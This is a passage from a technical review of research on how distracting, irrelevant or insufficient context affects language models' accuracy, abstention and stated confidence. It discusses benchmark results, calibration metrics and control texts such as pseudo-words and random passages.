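The most direct test of whether distractors lower confidence comes from *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), a paper on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues built a benchmark from 11 existing datasets, with 2,766 questions in each condition. Before a question, they placed random documents, random chat histories, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The retrieval datasets came with hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other datasets. Two checks by a language model then removed distractors that contained the right answer or changed what it should be. Most of the distracting texts were over 12,000 tokens long.

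To measure confidence, they gave the model between zero and ten hard distractors per question on four of the datasets. At each step of the output, they computed an entropy from the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. The output's score appears to be the average of the ten highest entropies, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. This score rose steadily with the number of distractors on all four datasets.

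The paper plots this rise without naming the model. The axes are marked from 0.1 to 0.64. Ten equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats, so even with ten distractors, the scores were far below their maximum.

The accuracy scores come from a separate test that did not use the series from zero to ten. The table gives three models' scores on the same four datasets, first without distractors and then with hard distractors.

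| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 94.0 → 60.5 | 93.0 → 33.7 | 93.0 → 74.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 → 35.2 | 55.3 → 39.6 | 53.0 → 33.6 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 87.3 → 37.4 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| TauBench Retail (tool use) | 74.8 → 25.2 | 63.9 → 26.3 | 67.8 → 25.4 |

These drops are large, but the paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" overstates the typical loss. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, and it uses a harmonic mean over the 11 datasets, which a single very low score can lower sharply. This model's score on TauBench Retail fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall loss is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

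Random documents and chats also reduced accuracy, usually by less. Averages like these can hide questions on which the added text helped. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5.4 answers that irrelevant text improved and others that it made worse.

All seven models date from 2025, so the losses may differ in size for the strongest models of late 2026. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models lost less, but most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion versions performed almost identically.

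### Uncertain reasoning and uncertain answers

Lee and colleagues measure entropy over everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so it isn't the same as confidence in the final answer. A token might have high entropy because two answers are both likely, or because a sentence could start with either "So" or "Therefore".

A longer output can also raise the score. Suppose one token in a hundred has an entropy of 1 and the rest have 0. An output of 500 tokens has five high-entropy tokens, so its ten highest entropies average 0.5. An output of 1,500 tokens has fifteen, so the average is 1. The score doubles although the model is no less certain per token. This would have affected the result if outputs got longer as the number of distractors rose, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

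Measuring entropy only at the final answer would create a different problem, because the model has usually written down its conclusion by then and the answer repeats it. If half of a model's reasoning traces conclude that Lincoln was born in 1809 and half that he was born in 1843, and each trace assigns 99% probability to its own conclusion at the end, the entropy at the final token is only 0.08 bits in every trace. But across many runs the two years appear equally often, so the entropy over answers is 1 bit. Measuring confidence in the answer therefore requires sampling many traces and comparing their conclusions, as semantic entropy does for short answers.

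The accuracy figures suggest that uncertain reasoning can end in consistent answers. On most of the datasets, Lee and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. They set $k$ to 8 where a benchmark didn't define it, which probably includes BBQ. BBQ questions have three options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 96% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 33.7% with hard distractors. If $k$ was 8, then on most questions few or none of its samples can have been right, which guessing can't explain. Some traces may have ended without a valid choice. Otherwise, the model was often consistently wrong, which counts as high confidence when confidence is measured by agreement between samples.

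Longer reasoning didn't correct the errors. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, the longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and TauBench Retail and less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on all four. This comparison doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes errors, since reasoning that has already gone wrong may also run longer.

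### Similarity or length?

Distractors make a prompt longer as well as more confusing, and length alone can hurt accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in three ways.

They used a sentence encoder (a network that turns a text into a vector) to score how similar each distractor was to its question, then sorted the pairs into five bins by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the reasoning got longer. Output length had almost no relationship with distractor length over a range of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (a correlation of −0.115). They also mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. Mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind, and the mixture of all three lowered it most.

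The mixing test is good evidence that content matters apart from length. The similarity result is harder to interpret because the five bins combine random documents, random chats and hard distractors. The most similar texts were probably mostly hard distractors, many of which were generated using a prompt for "typical pitfalls" and "near-miss reasoning". They may have had an effect more because they were written to confuse than because they were similar to the question. Sorting only the random documents by similarity would help separate these two explanations.

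None of this was done for entropy. Ten distractors make a longer prompt than one, and the entropy test didn't hold total length constant, so it can't show how much of the rise in entropy came from the distractors' content. Input and output length weren't linked, so longer outputs are less likely to have inflated the score, but a longer prompt may still raise the entropy of each token.

### Three explanations for the loss of confidence

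A passage could lower a model's confidence by naming competing candidates, by weakening the model's recall of facts learned in training, or by leading it to correctly detect that the passage lacks the answer. All three can raise entropy, but they shift probability to different outputs.

| Explanation | Where the probability goes | What happens to the answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Competing candidates | Answers that the text names or suggests | They shrink but keep their proportions |
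| Weaker recall | Any other answer, including ones absent from the text | The leading answer loses ground to the others |
| Recognition that the answer is missing | "I don't know" or a similar reply | They all shrink |

#### Competing candidates

One of the BBQ examples in Lee and colleagues' paper shows competition. In it, two parents, Noor and Miguel, refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the model is asked which of them strictly obeys their husband. The question doesn't contain enough information to settle this, and without a distractor the model answered accordingly. The hard distractor contained stories about the same people, and the model then reasoned from a scene in which Noor accepts her husband's view. This distractor passed the checks because it didn't contain the right answer, but it is close to a false passage because it supplied evidence for a wrong one.

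In a separate test on simple arithmetic with irrelevant numbers added, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave more attention to the distracting tokens when it got the answer wrong. That fits the idea of competition, as does the finding that rewarding models for picking out the useful text made distracted reasoning less common. But a model could also attend more to distracting tokens because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

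When a model gives a wrong answer, the right one is often close behind. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, looked at the first answer token in questions whose passages did contain the answer. When the model was wrong, the right token still ranked second to fourth 43% of the time and in the top ten 66% of the time. Normalized entropy was also higher for wrong answers (0.36) than for right ones (0.29). These figures don't show whether the passage had made the competing wrong tokens more likely.

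#### Weaker recall

If a passage without the answer makes a model less accurate than no passage, it must be interfering with answers the model would have given from its weights. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave a small open model, nanochat, the highest-ranked search result that didn't contain the answer. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on Natural Questions and 1.5 points on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. But competing candidate answers would also lower accuracy.

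Probabilities alone often can't separate the two explanations. In the earlier Lincoln distribution, 1809 has a probability of 70% and the entropy is 1.16 bits. If a passage adds 2 to the logit for 1843, the probability of 1809 falls to 43% and the entropy rises to 1.41 bits. If the passage instead subtracts 1.1 from the logit for 1809, that probability falls to 44% and the entropy rises to 1.50 bits. Someone who recorded only the entropy and the probability of the right answer would see almost the same result in both cases.

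*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a sentence from the prompt separately from the sentence's effect on other responses. It uses log-probabilities, so some of the second effect could still come from the first, because other responses must together lose whatever probability the repeated sentence gains.

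In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of five base models, which have had no training to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their main example, putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit for Berlin by 1.1. This drop doesn't by itself show weaker recall, because the probabilities would stay the same if every other logit also fell by 1.1. So they also traced what individual attention heads contributed to the prediction.

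They found a small set of heads that shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. The information these heads took from the text promoted words related to it but had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit. That logit fell because the heads passed on less information from the question. Competition and weaker recall therefore both occur in these models, but they have different sources. The knowledge still seems to be available, since the layers that add facts about Germany still did so, but less of it reaches the answer.

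Kukreja and colleagues selected the heads partly for their reduced support for the right answer, so that reduction was expected. Its source is more informative, as is the heads' promotion of words from the text, which played no part in the selection. In a causal test, stopping about ten of these heads from reading the context restored 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks. But blocking the heads both removes the text's contribution and strengthens the question's, so this recovery doesn't show which matters more. The study measured logits, probabilities and accuracy but not entropy, so it can't show how much each effect contributed to the rise in entropy that Lee and colleagues reported.

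#### Recognizing that the answer is missing

Lower confidence would be good if it meant that the model had detected that it couldn't answer, but the only way to find out is to read the replies. Entropy is a poor test because it can rise or fall as probability moves to "I don't know". Suppose half of the probability in the mixture model's firm memory (0.9 and 0.1) moves there. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.23 bits. If 95% moves, the entropy falls to 0.31 bits, because the model is now nearly certain to decline.

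Most of Lee and colleagues' questions can't test whether a model recognizes that the answer is missing, because the problems remain solvable with distractors added and declining would be a mistake. BBQ is an exception, since the right choice in the paper's BBQ examples is the option saying that there isn't enough information. All seven models did worse on BBQ with hard distractors, whereas their scores should have held up if the distractors had made them better at recognizing missing information. In the examples of failure, the models switched from "cannot answer" to naming a person. At least on these questions, the distractors made the models less likely to say that the answer was missing.

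## When does text that lacks the answer make a model more confident?

In the mixture model, confidence rises when a language model has no firm memory of the answer and the text points to a single candidate. Much of the evidence on larger models is about how often they decline to answer, which is a less direct measure of confidence.

### Fewer refusals with retrieved text

Joren and colleagues published their study of sufficient context in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Their main tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Gemma 2 27B, in versions released between May and August 2024.

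Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate whether each question's context was sufficient. They gave it the question, the passages and one worked example, and instructed it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the passages contained the correct answer matched the labels on 81%, and this method requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

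This rater labeled the context sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time, but for only 45% of those in MuSiQue, where a question requires combining two to four facts.

The models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because Joren and colleagues don't name the datasets they come from. Gemini's 100% matches their result for FreshQA, where declining to answer without a search is sensible. Claude's 52% can't be its rate across all the questions in any of their three main datasets, because with retrieved text it answered more than half of each correctly. The figure probably covers only the questions with insufficient context.

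Gemma's errors provide stronger evidence. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that the model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These percentages apparently describe different sets of questions, since they match 51 of all 500 MuSiQue questions and 183 of the 277 whose context was insufficient. Those 277 may have been harder. But if these counts are right, Gemma's error rate on them more than tripled, because it would have been only 18% without context even if all 51 errors were among them.

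For the 115 cases with human labels, Joren and colleagues report all three outcomes. The table gives them as percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
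| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient context, every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly. This complicates the paper's claim, based on the larger datasets, that models without sufficient context tend to hallucinate more than they abstain. Claude's share of wrong answers was 33 percentage points higher with insufficient context than with sufficient context, but GPT-4o's was only 3 points higher. The sample is small, so each question accounts for almost 2 points in the last three columns.

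### Right answers from insufficient context

On the three larger datasets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, probably mostly from memory. But some correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that a model had answered correctly without context, so they examined examples to find other reasons.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and similar odds when asked which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context included a description of the game and the fact that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer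 that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. Text can also clarify an ambiguous question without answering it.

The automatic rater also makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain much of the 35–62%. Its precision and recall on the human-labeled cases imply that about 8% of its "insufficient" labels were wrong.

The success rate also depends heavily on the questions. In the human-labeled set, which Joren and colleagues designed to be difficult, the models were right only 8–23% of the time with insufficient context.

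An increase in a model's confidence is sometimes justified even when the text it reads is insufficient to answer the question. For example, the text may supply one of two facts the answer requires when the model already learned the other in training.

### Why abstention is indirect evidence

Joren and colleagues suggest that models abstain less because any contextual information may increase their confidence. Rashtchian and Juan offer the same possible explanation, writing that added context "seems to increase the model's confidence". Neither compares a model's confidence with and without context.

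Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is at least some threshold. If its confidence is 60% and the threshold is 70%, it declines to answer. A passage that raises its confidence to 80% will make it answer, but so will an instruction that lowers the threshold to 50% without changing its confidence. Counting abstentions can't distinguish between these two cases.

Measuring confidence would help to distinguish a lower threshold for answering from higher confidence. If only the threshold falls, the model's average confidence in the answers it gives should fall, because it now gives answers it would previously have withheld. If the text raises the model's confidence, the model should be more confident in the same answer with the text than without it.

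### Using both confidence and sufficiency

Joren and colleagues collected confidence scores, but they used them to decide which answers a system should withhold. Their method, selective generation, combines a model's rating of its own answer with a label for whether the context is sufficient.

For open models, the confidence rating was P(True), which involved sampling 20 answers per question and asking the model five times whether the answer was correct. For proprietary models, so many queries would cost too much, so the rating was verbal confidence. A smaller model, FLAMe, produced the sufficiency label. It read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any chunk was.

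A logistic regression then estimated the chance that the answer was wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. With illustrative weights of 2, −3 and −1, an answer that the model rates at 80% has an estimated 40% chance of being wrong if the context is insufficient and 20% if it is sufficient. A system that withholds answers with an estimated chance of error above 30% would give only the answer with sufficient context.

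Moving that cut-off changes the coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Joren and colleagues found that adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when the system answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and over 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero.

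The gains from adding the label suggest that the models' ratings were often too high when the context was insufficient, relative to answers with sufficient context. If the ratings had already fully reflected the missing information, the label would have added nothing. But the gains don't show that the context raised the ratings, because the models might have been just as overconfident without it.

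### Direct measurements of stated confidence

In January 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*NAACL* 2026) reported controlled tests of how added passages change a model's verbal confidence. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025). They took 800 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and 150 from Bamboogle. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

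The baseline prompt contained one "gold" passage, which supported the right answer. In the other conditions, the researchers added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Irrelevant passages were about unrelated topics. Relevant passages shared an entity, a type of relation or a theme with the question but didn't answer it. Counterfactual passages supported a wrong answer.

The table averages results over the four datasets and three positions of the gold passage. An AUROC above 0.5 means right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Liu and colleagues show average confidence only in a graph, for Natural Questions and Bamboogle, so the table gives only the direction in which it changed.

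| Passages | Average confidence | Llama: calibration error | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek: calibration error | DeepSeek: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | Baseline | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and irrelevant | Higher | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and relevant | Higher | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and counterfactual | Similar | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

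Irrelevant passages raised the models' stated confidence. Llama's calibration error rose by three-quarters, and its confidence became only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is weaker for the DeepSeek model, whose calibration error rose by 0.013, less than the 0.035 margin of error the researchers give for a dataset of 800 questions.

Calibration error can rise without a rise in confidence. If a model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the error triples. Counterfactual passages seem to have had this kind of effect, because confidence stayed about the same while calibration error increased about fivefold.

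In one example, the gold passage gave the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons* as Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages named other planets. Llama's response mentioned the conflict and gave one of the wrong planets, with a stated confidence of 80%.

The graph of average confidence is therefore the main evidence that irrelevant and relevant passages made the models more confident. The graph combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much more confident the models became when they were wrong.

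#### When the gold passage is missing

In all of these conditions, the prompt still contained a passage with the answer. The results show that useless text can raise a model's confidence when it also has good evidence, but contexts in which no passage contains the answer were not tested.

Liu and colleagues tested Llama with three added passages and no gold passage. They report calibration error and AUROC but not average confidence. They also tested the model without any passages, which gives a rough comparison.

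| Passages | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.538 | 0.587 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Relevant only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

With only irrelevant passages, calibration error was about half what it was with no passages, most likely because Llama stated lower confidence. On Bamboogle, the error was 0.796 without passages, so the model must have been very confident in answers that were mostly wrong. With irrelevant passages, the error was 0.225. Unrelated text is unlikely to have made many more answers right, so stated confidence probably fell by tens of percentage points. Perhaps the model stated low confidence because the passages didn't contain the answer.

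The two tests may have used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In tests with real search results, switching from a direct prompt to a step-by-step reasoning prompt changed Llama's average calibration error by only 0.04–0.05.

StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was an exception. Llama's calibration error on it rose from 0.200 without passages to 0.345 with irrelevant ones. Without the average confidence, we can't tell whether Llama became too confident or not confident enough, because a model that states 20% confidence and is right 60% of the time is also badly calibrated.

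Irrelevant passages raised Llama's stated confidence when they accompanied a good passage, but probably lowered it on most of the datasets when they were the only text. The models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may respond differently.

### Do models treat the presence of text as evidence?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models derive "false certainty" from having more information in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant. On this view, the presence of passages itself works as evidence that an answer is well supported. The results without a gold passage are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this idea, since three irrelevant passages should have made Llama more confident than none. There are at least three other explanations for why models might answer more readily, or sound surer, when given text.

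#### The wording of the prompt

When supplying retrieved text, Joren and colleagues prompted models to give an accurate and concise answer based only on the search results. The prompt included an example with an answer and an instruction to end the response with "The answer is:", but no option to say "I don't know". Instructions like these could lower a model's threshold for answering, regardless of their effect on its confidence, so they may account for some of the fall in abstentions.

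A fairer test would give the model the option to decline both with and without passages, as Joren and colleagues did with two smaller models in their fine-tuning experiments. Also testing both conditions without that option would show whether the prompt wording and the passages have separate effects.

Wording probably doesn't explain why confidence rose when Liu and colleagues added passages to the gold one, because the instructions stayed the same. But they also found that wording can affect calibration. A prompt telling models to classify each passage, and to rely on their own knowledge if the passages conflicted or didn't answer the question, gave lower average calibration error than the ordinary step-by-step prompt in all four models tested. In Llama, for example, the error fell from 0.377 to 0.314. But AUROC also fell in three of the four models, so the prompt may have made those models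 more cautious in general without making them better at recognizing their errors.

#### The expectation that supplied text is useful

People who attach documents to a question usually expect them to help. A model may have learned this from its training data, where questions about a document probably tend to have answers in it. It could then be more likely to answer because it infers that the documents contain the answer, not because it counts any text as support.

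One way to test these explanations is to give a model the same irrelevant passage under two labels, "search result" and "randomly chosen text." Confidence should rise more with the first label if the model treats search results as more likely to be useful, but by the same amount with both if the presence of text is enough.

The existing prompts don't settle this. Liu and colleagues described all their passages as retrieved, including the irrelevant ones. Joren and colleagues warned the model that some search results might be irrelevant, which should have weakened the expectation, but they didn't compare results with and without the warning.

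The idea that a model expects the passages it is given to be useful fits the results without a gold passage better than the idea that it treats any text as evidence. The model can drop this expectation when three passages are unrelated to the question, but it might keep it longer when the passages are on topic.

#### A change in answering style

Documents may also change how a model writes. Joren and colleagues asked for an "engaging" explanation in an "unbiased and journalistic tone". Text in that style seldom includes remarks like "I'm not sure", so the model could stop expressing doubt even if its probabilities for the possible answers stayed the same.

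A change in style would affect abstention rates and any confidence score based on hedging phrases. It should affect semantic entropy less, because semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Soudani and colleagues found that Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy on PopQA fell with irrelevant documents. Style alone therefore doesn't easily explain the fall, though their prompts also differed in other ways.

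Liu and colleagues required a final answer followed by a percentage in every condition. Using the same format reduces the effect of style on the result but doesn't eliminate it, because the model generates the percentage after its reasoning, and a confident-sounding explanation may lead to a higher number.

#### A contrast between passages

Another possibility is that a passage that answers the question stands out next to two passages about unrelated topics, which may make the model surer that it has found the right source. When all the passages are irrelevant, none stands out, and it is easier to see that the answer is missing. This would explain why irrelevant passages seem to have opposite effects with and without a gold passage.

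If contrast were the whole explanation, confidence should rise mainly for answers taken from the gold passage, most of which would be right, and AUROC should improve. Instead, AUROC fell in both models. Contrast could still be the whole explanation if most scores had moved close to 100%, leaving little difference between right and wrong answers. Plotting the scores for right and wrong answers separately would show whether this happened.

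## What do controls with meaningless or unrelated text show?

Adding a passage before a question makes the prompt longer, may change its format, and introduces a topic, a vocabulary and sometimes new candidate answers. If a model becomes more confident that Lincoln was born in 1843 after a passage about his son is added, the cause could be the passage's content, or any text of the same length might have had a similar effect. Researchers use control texts, which keep some of these features and remove others, to find out which ones matter.

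### What each control keeps

The table compares five controls with an ordinary passage about the question.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words ("nwz grfogdm qzdk") | Length in tokens | Real words, grammar, topic and candidate answers |
| Random tokens | Length and some real words | Grammar and topic |
| Random webpages | Length, real words, grammar and meaning | Any link to the question, except by chance |
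| Unrelated questions and answers | Real words, meaning and the format of the task | Any link to this particular question |
| Shuffled passage ("1843 son Robert in born eldest was") | Length and every word, including candidate answers | Grammar and the relations between the words |

If pseudo-words change a model's answers as much as a distractor does, the effect doesn't depend on meaning. If a shuffled passage has less effect than the original, the effect depends on the claims in the passage as well as its words.

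None of these controls isolates the effect of length perfectly. Pseudo-words split into tokens of only about two characters each and resemble little that a model saw in training, so their effect could come from their strangeness.

### Random documents that seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), an early set of such tests, measured accuracy, not confidence. It gave four small open models questions from Natural Questions, each next to a passage containing the answer, and then added random Wikipedia passages before that passage. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage but rose to 58.6% with 14. MPT-7B's rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four, while Falcon-7B did worse with any number of random passages than with none.

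In another test, adding 15 random Wikipedia passages to four real search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of about 35%. Reddit posts raised it to 27.9%, and sentences made of random words to 26.3%. The random words helped slightly more than the Wikipedia passages, so the gain can't have depended on useful content.

Cuconasu and colleagues offered a tentative explanation based on attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the prompt. Earlier work had linked very low attention entropy to degenerate outputs, and adding random passages tripled the entropy. Attention entropy differs from predictive entropy, so the increase doesn't show that the model became less confident in its answers.

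Two years later, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gains and then changed the prompt. The original prompt told models to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens and didn't use the chat format that chat models are trained on. The table shows how Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed as they changed these settings one after another.

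| Setup | Answer passage alone | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Output limit also raised to 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Five-token rule and "NO-RES" also removed | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Random passages appear to add 53 percentage points in the first row and subtract 32 in the second, even though both rows use the same model and questions. With the original prompt, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a repeat of the instructions. With the chat format, the 15-token limit often cut the model off before it reached the answer, and did so more often when the prompt contained random passages.

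Under the final settings, none of the five models tested did better with 14 random passages than with none. Only Qwen2.5 still improved slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4% accuracy, under a different instruction that let models say they were unsure.

Most of the original benefit therefore came from getting the model to answer in the expected form. Studies of confidence face the same risk, because a score computed on a placeholder or a half-finished sentence doesn't measure the model's confidence in an answer.

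### Stable averages and unstable answers

*The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) tested newer models and looked at individual questions as well as averages. The researchers took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. In the main test, they put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words in a separate user message before the question. They sampled 20 answers to each question without added text and 20 with it, using ten different pseudo-word texts.

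Let $s_{i0}$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ the chance when text $j$ comes first. The average change for that question over $M$ texts is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, whether it is a gain or a loss:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

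A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions where accuracy drops most. Suppose that in a set of ten questions, added text raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 70% on one, lowers it from 90% to 40% on another and doesn't change it on the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

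With only 20 samples per condition, chance alone would produce some apparent instability. The researchers estimated this amount by comparing random groups of answers from the condition without added text, then subtracted it from the measured instability. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this correction lowered the instability estimate from 6.7 to 4.6 points.

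The table gives the corrected results for six of the eight models on MMLU-Pro. The models used no reasoning, or the least they allowed.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
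| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's average accuracy stayed the same, but its chance of a right answer fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. An instability of 4.3 points could mean that 4.3% of questions flipped completely or that a larger share changed partially. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the change.

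$\Delta_i$ averages over ten texts before the absolute value is taken, so opposite effects cancel out. Instability therefore reflects what the texts have in common, such as length and strangeness, and probably understates how much any one text can change an answer.

As in *HACK*, the affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, although they were fairly repeatable within each model (0.73 between random halves of the samples). Changes tended to be larger on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency didn't predict whether the text would help or hurt.

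Pseudo-words can also cause factual errors. GPT-5.4 correctly said that Liverpool finished second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but answered Napoli when pseudo-words preceded the question. Models become more likely to output words that have appeared in the prompt, even random ones, but copying can't explain this context-induced hallucination because the context contained no wrong answer.

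#### Question-and-answer turns

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, random webpages, and a chat history in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The chat history caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They suspect this is because its format is closest to the task, but they didn't test that explanation. Pasting the same exchanges into a single message as plain text would help test it, by removing the turns while keeping the content. The model's own earlier answers might also matter, since they give it a pattern to continue.

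However, the chat history didn't always cause the most degradation. Pseudo-words had the highest worst-tail degradation of the four kinds of text on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA. Questions that changed under one kind of text tended to change under another, but the correlations were modest (0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA). This is consistent with added text having both a general effect and effects specific to each kind.

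#### Length and reasoning effort

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words made answers on MMLU-Pro less stable. Ten tokens barely lengthen a prompt, so the extra message or the odd text itself probably matters more than length in that case. Longer texts generally had larger effects. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after 100.

Length also changed which questions were affected, so a long text doesn't simply amplify the effect of a short one. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

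Reasoning made answers more stable. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, though going from medium to high didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further. For GPT-4.1, a prompt to think step by step cut instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

One example suggests why extra steps might help. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then worked out 20 and corrected itself. With pseudo-words in the prompt, it again chose 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 instead of correcting itself. A single example is weak evidence, but researchers have found a similar loss of self-correction in tests on reasoning models.

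### Shorter reasoning and higher confidence

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on olympiad mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. Each problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare labeled "old data", after an unrelated problem in an earlier turn, or together with a second problem in the same message.

The models nearly always reasoned less when the prompt contained something besides the problem. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions after an unrelated conversation turn. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 24,180 reasoning tokens when given the problem alone and 11,876 when a passage of Shakespeare came first, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The one exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasoned slightly more on olympiad problems after an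 unrelated turn.

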